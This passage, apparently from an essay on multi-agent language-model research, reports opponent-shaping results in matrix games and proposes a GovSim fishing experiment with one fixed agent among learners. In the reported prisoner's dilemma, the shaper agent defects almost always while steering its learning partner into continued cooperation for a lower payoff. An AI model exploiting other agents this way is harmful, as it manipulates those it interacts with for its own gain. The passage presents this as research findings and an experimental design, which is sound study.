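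The shapers in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* faced a partner that was still learning. Both players were copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small model, and they could choose moves but not talk. The partner updated its weights after each 20-round episode, and the shaper only after five episodes.

| Game | Two ordinary learners, average payoff | Shaper | Learning partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
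| Chicken | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a changed reward for the shaper | 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the shaper defected almost all the time while leading its partner to keep cooperating. The total payoff doubled, but the partner earned far less than it would have through mutual defection. In the last game, the researchers changed only the shaper's rewards so that mutual cooperation was its best outcome, and both agents learned to cooperate.

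The stag hunt needed no such change. Without a shaper, 90% of runs settled on hunting hare, but with one, both players learned to hunt stag.

### The experiment that is missing

A brief search found no 2026 experiment in which one informed or committed language model shares a resource with a larger group while the other models' weights are being trained. Faulkner and colleagues come closest, with one leader among up to twenty agents, but they train no agents during the runs. Both training studies involve learners, but they have only two players at a time and no resource that can run out.

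The GovSim lake could be used for the missing test of whether one agent can prevent overfishing among agents that learn. In groups of five, ten and twenty models, all but one would train on their own catches, and the remaining model's weights would be fixed. In some groups, the fixed model would only take less. In others, it would also tell the rest the sustainable limit before the first harvest, or warn them that it would fish harder if they exceeded the limit, and carry out the warning if they did. Another set of groups would get the limit from a neutral notice, to separate the effect of the information from the influence of the agent. The researchers would need to keep training the other models long after they began to cooperate, to see whether the cooperation lasted.

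I expect good advice would save the lake early on but gradually lose its effect. Each learner would discover that a ton it leaves in the water brings it back only 0.4 tons in a group of five, and 0.1 tons in a group of twenty. The threat might stay effective longer, but only if the fixed agent could catch enough fish to make overfishing unprofitable without emptying the lake.
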